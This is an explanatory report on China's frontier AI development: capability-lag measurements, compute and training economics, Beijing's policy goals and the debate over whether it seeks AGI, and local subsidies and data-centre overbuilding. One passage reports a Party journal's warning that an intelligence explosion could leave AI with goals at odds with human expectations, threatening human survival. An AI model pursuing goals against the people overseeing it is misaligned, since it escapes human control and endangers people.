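# How Authoritarian States Develop Powerful AI, and Why Their Progress Is Hard to Forecast

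## Which states, what kind of AI, and what must be forecast

Many governments that do not answer to voters want powerful artificial intelligence for economic growth, control at home and war. Among these states, only China has companies that build AI models close to the best in the world. In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers a model learns) anyone can download and run, though the training data and code may stay private. Their models are some months behind frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models in the world at a given date.

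Those months are a capability lag, the time between one country's models reaching a level of performance and another's reaching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag for open-weight models by finding the first day on which a public proprietary model had scored as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no open-weight model scored higher.

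The research organisation Epoch AI, whose own index also includes closed Chinese models, puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier over that period was American. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI's is an average over years, while the other is a snapshot taken soon after a strong Chinese release. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the last week of November, American models filled the top ten places on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote on them, and the best Chinese model came 22nd. On Arena's separate list for building web pages, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth.

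No other authoritarian state is close to China in AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. Differences in compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, may explain the gap. Epoch's customs data suggest that since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and less than a fifth in all other countries combined.

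In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls (government rules that ban transfers of goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for them) on the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), undermined American estimates that China lagged by six to 12 months. On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own AI export controls. The draft required exporters to start registering their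 transfers immediately, before any rule was final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Which states

An authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and whose rulers face few independent courts, media or legislatures. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The report comes from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Of the 92 autocracies, 57 are electoral, including Russia, and 35 are closed, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. In an electoral autocracy, citizens can vote in multi-party elections but lack the freedoms of association or expression that would make the vote meaningful (Our World in Data, *Political regime*, 2026). The number of authoritarian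 states depends on where one draws the line, and V-Dem draws it broadly enough to include India and Indonesia, where opposition parties still win office.

Even under the stricter definition, the label covers systems with little in common. China is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the government, the army and, to a varying degree, companies. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, Russia has had one dominant leader since 1999, Iran has an unelected clerical head above its elected president, and North Korea passes power from father to son. These differences matter a good deal for AI. A Gulf monarchy with oil income and American goodwill can buy chips that Iran cannot get because of sanctions. China has large private technology companies and a home market big enough to support them, and its leaders have to steer firms they do not run day to day, such as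 Alibaba and Moonshot.

Knowing that a state is authoritarian is therefore of little help in predicting whether it will develop frontier AI. Of V-Dem's 92 autocracies, only China is near the frontier, so concentrated power does not rule out frontier AI but is probably not enough to produce it. The explanation for China's position must include things that most authoritarian states lack.

### Making a frontier model

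A developer first needs AI chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. These chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor that supplies data fast enough to keep it running at full speed. HBM is a main bottleneck in Chinese chip production. Countries and companies own a mix of old and new chips, both American and Chinese, so analysts convert the whole stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (announced in 2022) that would have the same computing power.

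Then comes data. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model receives text, predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the training software nudges the parameters so that the error shrinks. This goes on over trillions of tokens. The unit for the total work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the sum:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

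Here N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10²⁴.

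An H100 chip in practice performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 10,000 of them would complete DeepSeek-V3's training in about ten days. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that one threshold in China's draft controls is 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same 10,000 chips more than nine months.

A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant or programmer. In post-training, developers show it good answers and set it tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a test, then strengthen whatever led to success. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's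 share fell from 67% to 7%. This shift weakens the common argument that China must have an advantage in AI because it is a surveillance state with masses of data on its citizens. Raw data helps mainly with pre-training, and Qian points out that Chinese and American developers pre-train on much the same web, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Post-training needs specialised tasks and worked solutions, and China's industry for producing them is young.

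Developers can also get training material more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do this to some extent, often with their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Beijing rejects the accusation as baseless.

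All this takes researchers, who choose the design and run many experiments before the main training run. Researchers need chips to try out ideas, so the number a lab can use depends on its compute. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

Finally, someone has to run the model for its users. Every answer uses compute, so a developer short of chips must divide them between serving customers and developing its next model. Publishing the weights eases the problem a little, since others can then run the model on their own machines, but it also makes the model harder to charge for.

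### Four things to get right

A country's AI trajectory has at least four parts: what its leaders intend, what inputs it has, what its models can do, and how it puts AI to use. Each leaves different evidence, and a forecaster can be well informed about one and wrong about another. Qian finds that many American claims about a Chinese lead come from mistaking ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities.

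Intentions are the hardest to observe, although official statements are plentiful. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that no single country should dominate AI and that it must stay under human control (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The speech is good evidence of the position China wants to present abroad, but weak evidence of what Xi would do if a Chinese company were about to take the lead. The same difficulty affects the dispute over whether Beijing seeks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ, so an official who uses the term may not mean what an American laboratory does.

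Inputs such as chips, money and power stations seem easier to estimate because they can be counted, but smuggling makes China's chip supply uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. National totals can also mislead, because one input cannot always replace another. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that no amount of power can replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

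Outsiders have their best data on capabilities, which public tests measure, but the tests disagree with one another. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in Arena's front-end coding comparison on its release. In the same month, the UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026), by two government bodies, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. Public tests also cover only what developers release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Even with a good measure, forecasts can be wrong. Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the same look-back method as Raschka to predict the date when open models would draw level. On that date, the best open model was 93 days behind.

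Deployment is the AI that people in the country encounter, such as chatbots, office software, police cameras and drones. It need not follow the frontier. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi are used across Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices, according to DW, which describes the technology behind them as "good enough". Chinese officials say that daily use, measured in tokens, has grown more than a thousandfold in two years, but this figure measures volume and gives little indication of what the tokens were used for. The most helpful evidence of the state's own use is the procurement notice, a published record of what a government or military body wants to buy or has bought. A notice shows that an office wanted a system, and sometimes that it paid for one, but not whether the system works or whether anybody uses it.

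The leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* summarises an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The measured lead is about seven months. An analyst who had counted every chip correctly, but forecast from the chips alone, would therefore have overestimated China's lag by about six months.

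The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months. That estimate rests on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's published experiments. ChinaTalk's writer would add two months to the seven-month figure because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer before release, but the resulting nine months is still well short of 13.

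Individual models also show that training compute and capability are only loosely related. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that November, took 4.2 × 10²⁴. It labels the first estimate speculative and the second likely. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute, yet it scored 147 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, with overlapping margins of error. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 on the same index is about eight points. Moonshot had four more months of other developers' progress to copy or learn from, which partly made up for having fewer chips. China's lag can therefore change even if its chips don't. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind with its current hardware if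 American developers managed to block distillation and the other ways of learning from their models.

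## How China's leadership sets its AI goals, and whether it seeks AGI

Xi Jinping usually announces China's national AI goals. He may do so at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, where he speaks after a briefing by an outside expert. The State Council writes the goals into policy documents with target dates. The Party's Central Committee includes them in its proposal for the next Five-Year Plan, the government writes the plan from that proposal, and ministries and provinces add their own targets. Outsiders can read what most of these stages produce, but they rarely learn who disagreed or why.

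### From a speech to a target

The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025, more than six years after the first. According to the fullest account, published by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, build AI systems free of foreign dependence, and use AI in industry. He also called AI's risks unprecedented. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI point out in *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, DigiChina's collection of expert comments, that the leadership had not described the risks that way before. In the same collection, Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes that Xinhua's account did not mention language models, AGI or superintelligence, although DeepSeek had released R1 only three months earlier.

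In June the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met to study Xi's instructions and told industrial officials to plan general and industry-specific AI models together. The State Council followed in August with its "AI+" opinions, a directive to add AI to existing sectors, from factories to public services. Its headline targets are for the use of AI. *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, from the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, gives them as a penetration rate above 70% by 2027, and above 90% by 2030, for new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The goal for 2035 is for China to have fully become an AI economy and society. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which is much more ambitious. If the target is only a penetration rate, officials might be able to report success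 once nine in ten people had a phone with an AI agent, even if many workplaces had hardly changed.

China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, covering 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. These plans influence budgets, regulation and what officials have to deliver. Many of the new plan's AI passages repeat the August opinions almost word for word, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The newsletter's count was 30, presumably by a different method, but AI is far more prominent by either count. Zheng Shanjie, who heads the state planning commission, cited a projection that the output of AI-related industries would pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

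Later documents can follow a speech by Xi closely. In April 2025 he asked for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response for AI. Eleven months later, the Five-Year Plan used nearly the same wording, and the planning commission promised in its own report to speed up work on a framework for controlling AI risks. But officials had been working on the idea before Xi took it up. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025. A speech by Xi can therefore come partway through a policy's development as well as at its start.

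Scientists also pass ideas up to the leadership. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in 2024 that the way to AGI was to fuse general and specialised models. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian finds the same thinking in the Five-Year Plan, which calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to advance in parallel. The resemblance does not prove that Zhou influenced the plan, since the industry ministry had given a similar instruction in June 2025 for ordinary industrial reasons.

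Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai was diplomacy more than planning. He was attending the World AI Conference for the first time since it began in 2018, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*, and his audience included foreign dignitaries and technology executives. Xinhua's summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), covers human control of AI, open-source cooperation, respect for different cultures, and an important role for the United Nations. It mentions neither AGI nor any domestic target.

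### The plan's 12 characters on AGI

The Five-Year Plan's reference to AGI is 12 Chinese characters long. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates it as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase ends a sentence that encourages work on AI agents, robots, swarms of cooperating machines, and multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this is half a sentence in a 140-page document.

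The plan gives far more space to practical uses of AI than to AGI. It has a separate AI+ programme for science, industry, culture, public services and government, and a full chapter on computing power. It also covers industrial data, test sites for AI applications, humanoid robots, and help for workers whose jobs AI may take. Qian notes that the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Nor does the work report that Premier Li Qiang delivered the same month to set the government's priorities for 2026, though Li did call in it for faster adoption of AI agents.

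The plan calls for the state to take "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance, but only to explore AGI. Chinese planners reserved their urgent language for dependence on foreign technology.

Translators disagree about the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. The second meaning would cover a chatbot that writes both poems and code. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's forum on the plan, prefers the second meaning. Qian thinks it no longer fits, because the same passage lists general-purpose large models separately, and the planners would hardly need two names for one thing. Qian's argument is the better one for the 2026 plan, but it does not establish that the planners mean what OpenAI or Anthropic would call AGI, or that they expect it soon.

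The Politburo had used the same term once before, in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, but what followed was much more modest than the wording alone suggested. ChinaTalk reports that a commentary in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task, and said it was at an early stage. The industry ministry then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

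### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in the second half of 2025 that China's leadership was not seeking AGI. They wrote that most of the influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step that would probably fall short of AGI, and that top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. They also saw no sign of a large investment like the Manhattan Project. Instead, the government was widening access to computing power and data so that more firms could use AI.

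Their best evidence is that China has no visible crash programme, which is still true at the end of 2026. Their point about the leaders needs a small correction, since the Five-Year Plan now includes AGI, though without a date. Their point about the advisers is more out of date. In mid-November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people close to the leadership regard very powerful AI as a foreign fantasy.

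The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published soon after the AI+ opinions, argues instead that AGI went from a long-term research prospect in 2017 to an explicit policy goal by 2025. It describes frontier research and wide deployment as parts of one strategy, in which deployment brings growth and legitimacy while research opens the way to an AGI that China controls. As evidence, it cites the 2017 AI plan, the two Politburo sessions, provincial programmes, the industry ministry's meeting and the AI+ opinions.

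Much of this evidence is weaker than the title suggests:

- **The 2017 plan** does contain the ambiguous term, in a phrase about mathematical models and theory. But the analysis itself later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.
- **Xi's 2018 speech** did not include the term, as the analysis concedes, and Toner found no mention of AGI in the account of the 2025 session.
- **The industry ministry's meeting** dealt with general large models, which the Five-Year Plan's authors went on to list separately from AGI.
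- **The AI+ milestones** for 2027 and 2030 measure how widely people use devices and agents. China could meet them with models no better than today's.

The provincial programmes are stronger evidence, because several have the term AGI in their names. Jamestown also deserves some credit for its timing, because a national plan included AGI a few months later.

A more recent article in The Wire China, from September 2026, argues more narrowly and persuasively that analysts concluded from Beijing's focus on deployment that China was not "AGI-pilled" (slang for convinced that AGI is coming soon). They were then surprised by frontier-level models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. The economist Diana Choyleva makes a similar argument in *China is betting on spreading AI*, saying that progress at the frontier and wide use reinforce each other because a capable model that is cheap to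 run can go into more factories and machines.

If that is right, the number of pages about industry cannot settle what leaders want from AGI, since a government that badly wanted AGI might still want its factories to use AI. Kimi K3 is evidence of Moonshot's aims but not necessarily the leadership's, because a company can pursue frontier AI for customers, prestige or its founder's convictions, whatever the Politburo thinks. Training frontier models and serving customers also require the same scarce chips. Choyleva notes that demand for Kimi K3 pushed Moonshot close to its capacity limits within 48 hours. An order from Beijing to prioritize either training or serving customers would be much better evidence of the leadership's priorities than the length of a chapter.

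In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic over whether China is seeking AGI. Their most useful exchange concerns why no Chinese company was then building a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The Believer blames American export controls. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips or more in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood half idle. The Skeptic therefore blames a lack of belief in AGI rather than a lack of chips. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but conceded that DeepSeek's success had brought more high-level meetings and more money.

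The Skeptic's reply only partly rebuts the Believer's. Those chips had many owners and varied in quality, so the national total overstates what any one company could have assembled. The total is better evidence about the state, which has the power to make owners cooperate but had not used it for this purpose.

Toner and Qian draw opposite conclusions from the choice of Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist from Xi'an Jiaotong University, to brief the Politburo in April 2025. To Toner, the choice of an older-generation researcher suggests that the leaders had no special interest in the latest developments. Qian considers it the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence among China's top leaders, because Zheng has his own conception of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Without a record of what Zheng told the Politburo,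 neither reading can be ruled out.

### Four groups, several meanings

Part of the disagreement comes from quoting different people. The top leaders are the most reticent. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has promised that China will not blindly follow trends or join unrestrained international competition. The dangers they emphasize are often political. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the intelligence service, warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten the security of its institutions and ideology. Costigan's impression is that policymakers will tacitly support whatever ends up being called AGI, as long as it is economically useful and reasonably safe.

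Advisers are divided. Yu Xiaohui, president of a state research academy for information technology, wrote in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (*Qiushi*, May 2026) that AI was moving from passive training to "self-evolution". Yu also sees diminishing returns from ever larger models and concludes that efficiency matters more. Gao Wen, who has briefed Xi on AI, said in early 2025 that the world was passing from weak to strong AI. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more for China than the grand narrative of AGI. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should come first.

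The heads of the laboratories are the most ambitious. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called AGI the company's destination, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, defined AGI in early 2025 as AI with more than 80% of human capabilities and made it the company's ultimate goal. By September he had changed that goal to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. But Baidu's Robin Li has argued that the best AI is still far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

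Some of this talk is salesmanship. Zhu Song-Chun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, complains in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise money. His institute promotes a rival approach, so he has an interest in saying this. The institute's showpiece is Tong Tong, a simulated child that began with a few toys in a small virtual room and now does household chores and interacts with a virtual family and neighbours.

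Zhu's approach is an unusual version of an idea common in China, that human-level intelligence needs experience of the physical world. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), describes this learning from experience as a closed loop. Developers first build a model that handles language and images and can predict the results of an action, then give it hands and feet. Each time the machine acts, the model trains on the result, and the loop starts again.

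American laboratories mostly expect a faster route, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the programming and research needed to build better AI. Software can run day and night in a data centre, while a robot is slowed by having to handle physical objects. Qian suggests that Chinese researchers favour the physical route partly because they are short of chips and have plenty of factories, though many seem to believe in it sincerely.

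The laboratories' work is closer to the American model than their theories imply. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute had already reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", and Qian warned in spring 2026 that outsiders who looked for that term would miss the work. But by November, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement a very plain idea.

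Local officials use the term AGI most freely and seem to define it most loosely, often as a label for industrial policy when they compete for companies. Beijing's city government issued measures to promote AGI in May 2023, Anhui province had a three-year plan for it, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed five branches of it, including robots and brain-inspired computing. In December 2023 Anhui's government co-hosted an AGI contest for more than 300 teams, with provincial subsidies of up to several million dollars for winning projects that moved there. The applications named in such programmes include healthcare, city management and self-driving cars.

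### Signs of a crash programme

An observation helps settle the dispute only if one side expects it and the other does not, so some of the most dramatic news helps little. For instance, both sides would expect companies to automate their own programming, because doing so saves money whether or not AGI is coming.

| Possible sign | Position in December 2026 | How much it would tell |
|---|---|---|
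| The best chips pooled in one training project | No public sign | A great deal |
| A leader, budget and deadline for AGI itself | No public sign; the dated targets concern use and output | A great deal |
| AGI among the premier's priorities for the year | Absent in March 2026 | A fair amount |
| Xi describing AGI as near or decisive | Not in the published accounts of his main AI speeches | A fair amount |
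| Party publications taking an intelligence explosion seriously | Yes, in *Qiushi*, in November 2026 | Something about belief, little about a race |
| Companies working on self-improving AI | Yes, at several | Little |
| Local AGI institutes and subsidies | Yes, since 2020 | Little |

Pooling is the easiest of these to misread. The national computing network in the Five-Year Plan is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity, so that existing chips do not sit idle, as Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum on the plan. It is not a single giant machine, and training one model is a very different task, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and work best side by side. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, a survey for *Qiushi* by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), counts 42 separate clusters of 10,000 chips and presents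 the number as a strength. In the DigiChina forum, however, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points to another line in the plan, on exploring "ultra-large" clusters. If the state built one and gave it to a single developer, the sceptics would have to reconsider their view.

All of this evidence is public, and a government hiding an AGI project would keep the clearest signs of it out of its five-year plans. The lack of public signs is therefore good evidence against an open national mobilisation but weaker evidence against a small secret effort.

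China's AI goals could change with little warning. Trivium China notes that the Five-Year Plan included AI agents even though they had become popular only a few months before it appeared. The premier's next annual work report, due in March 2027, will show whether the government has gone from planning to explore AGI by 2030 to planning to work on it in 2027.

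## How goals become money, companies and data centres

When China's leaders make AI a priority, ministries turn it into programmes, provinces and cities compete to host the projects, and companies, most of them private, build the models. The central government has firm control over the programmes but less over how cities respond. As a result, outsiders can often tell what China will build but not how much of it will be used.

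In January 2026, China's industry ministry and eight other agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing. It called for three to five general-purpose industrial models in use by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects in industries such as steel and pharmaceuticals. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* treats such targets as a guide to priorities, because the central government leaves the details to local officials. The central government also motivates them with money. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and a province that wants a share usually has to commit money of its own, which its officials then need results to justify.

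Cities then compete to attract companies. One common offer is the computing voucher, which typically covers 30% to 60% of a developer's bill for renting AI chips. The national planning commission encouraged vouchers in December 2023, and at least seven cities and provinces have introduced them. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. The terms often reflect national goals. Beijing's city government refunds 40% of the cost of Chinese-made computing power but 30% of the cost of foreign computing power. Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source, and 5 million yuan for an AI product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry. Cities also offer office space, faster logistics and meetings with city and provincial leaders, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The meetings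 may be the most valuable of these additional incentives.

The companies still make most of the technical decisions, and the new Five-Year Plan lets them make more. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes in DigiChina's forum that leading companies will be freer to choose methods, partners and budgets in state-funded projects. He reads this as an admission of weakness, because a larger share of scientific breakthroughs comes from state universities and institutes in China than in the United States, and companies often fail to turn them into products.

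### Why cities copy one another

Superiors reportedly judge local leaders on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. Graylin, who attended the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, traces every local AI policy to these four criteria. An AI project could help with at least the first three. Local leaders also have to produce visible results before they move to their next post, and a city can build a data centre much faster than a good research group.

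Copying is probably also the safer choice. A mayor who backs AI along with everyone else will not stand out if it disappoints, but one who stays out will have to explain that decision if the neighbouring city lands the next DeepSeek. None of the four measures includes how much of a data centre customers use once it opens. In September 2026 a commentary in the *Economic Daily*, a Party newspaper, criticised an attitude of "others are doing it, so I will too" and said that some places treated the speed of launching a project as a mark of good performance.

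Some places do specialise. Guizhou, a historically poor and mountainous province with no frontier developer, has cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate, and it has become a hub for outside organisations' data centres. *American Affairs* credits a national programme from 2022, which sends computing work from the coast to western provinces, but also maintains that Guizhou found its role without instructions from Beijing. These explanations do not fit together well, but both may be partly right, since the programme favoured places that already had cheap power and land.

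### Capable firms and empty racks

Local competition has probably helped China produce many capable companies, though it is hard to say how much. Hangzhou, one of the most generous cities, is home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and the robot maker Unitree. But DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund for money until 2026, and Alibaba was already a huge company long before computing vouchers existed. A better argument for local competition is that it puts pressure on companies. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics says in CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth* that it fosters innovation and hard work, but that China does not want too many unqualified firms in the same areas. Weaker competitors have begun to drop out. Exhibitors showed more than 100 models at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and Graylin found far fewer a year later.

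The surviving companies compete on price. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported that developers were offering discounts in June 2026 to win market share, and Semafor's *China’s AI giants target enterprise profits* reported that by August the price war threatened profit margins. Other prices rose steeply that year. According to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), Tencent Cloud raised prices for its core models by more than 430% in March, and ByteDance charged twice as much for its new Doubao model in June as for the previous one. Both strategies make sense when computing power is scarce, because a company can charge more to ration its chips or charge less to win customers it hopes to keep.

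China also has unused data centre capacity even though advanced computing power is scarce. *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the national occupancy rate for server racks at 71.4% at the end of June. *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, blamed some local state-backed companies for buying mid- and low-end chips that could not keep pace with large models. The research firm SemiAnalysis adds that many older data centres cannot house AI servers without expensive refitting. Analysts who count empty racks as spare capacity for a frontier model will therefore overestimate what China could do quickly.

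The losses fall largely on local governments, many of which are already deep in debt. Their off-the-books "hidden" debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later. But Beijing has been swapping this debt for official bonds, which makes it easier to repay but doesn't cancel it.

China has been through something similar with chips. Its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Swarajya reported that one company it backed, Tsinghua Unigroup, ran up more than $30 billion of debt against $8 billion in cash, and that a creditor asked a court to begin bankruptcy proceedings. Local governments wasted money too. TechNode (2022) describes HSMC, a Wuhan chipmaker whose founders knew nothing about semiconductors but persuaded a veteran of Taiwan's TSMC to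 run it. He resigned after a year, and the $18.5 billion project failed with its buildings unfinished, according to Caixin Global (2021).

Still, the Big Fund also backed the chipmaker SMIC and Unigroup's own subsidiary YMTC, which makes memory chips, and TechNode counts both among the fund's successes. Waste on this scale is evidence that China pays a lot for its technology, but it doesn't show that the spending produces nothing.

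Xi has complained about duplication for some time. In July 2025 he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. On 20 January 2026 he told provincial and ministerial leaders not to rush into new industries "blindly or recklessly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). Observers connected the remark with idle data centres, but Xi mentions neither these nor price wars in the quoted remarks. Xinhua's official summary of the speech, *Xi stresses securing good start for new five-year plan* (2026), omits the warning. On 9 October the Party and the cabinet went further, threatening to hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). A week later Xi repeated his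 warning at a computing hub in Inner Mongolia.

### Two trillion yuan and $725 billion

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about two trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Bloomberg compared this with the $725 billion that American companies such as Meta and Microsoft had set aside for AI in 2026 alone.

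These figures are not directly comparable. The Chinese sum, which comes from an early draft of the plan, covers five years, so it averages about $59 billion a year, a twelfth of the American figure. It also leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the American figure is all company spending. Labour, components and construction cost less in China, so the same amount of money buys more there.

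Even the origin of the two trillion yuan figure is unclear. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the same number in January 2025. Those officials were projecting total investment, whereas Bloomberg's sources described a plan that the state would fund mainly with government bonds and state investment funds.

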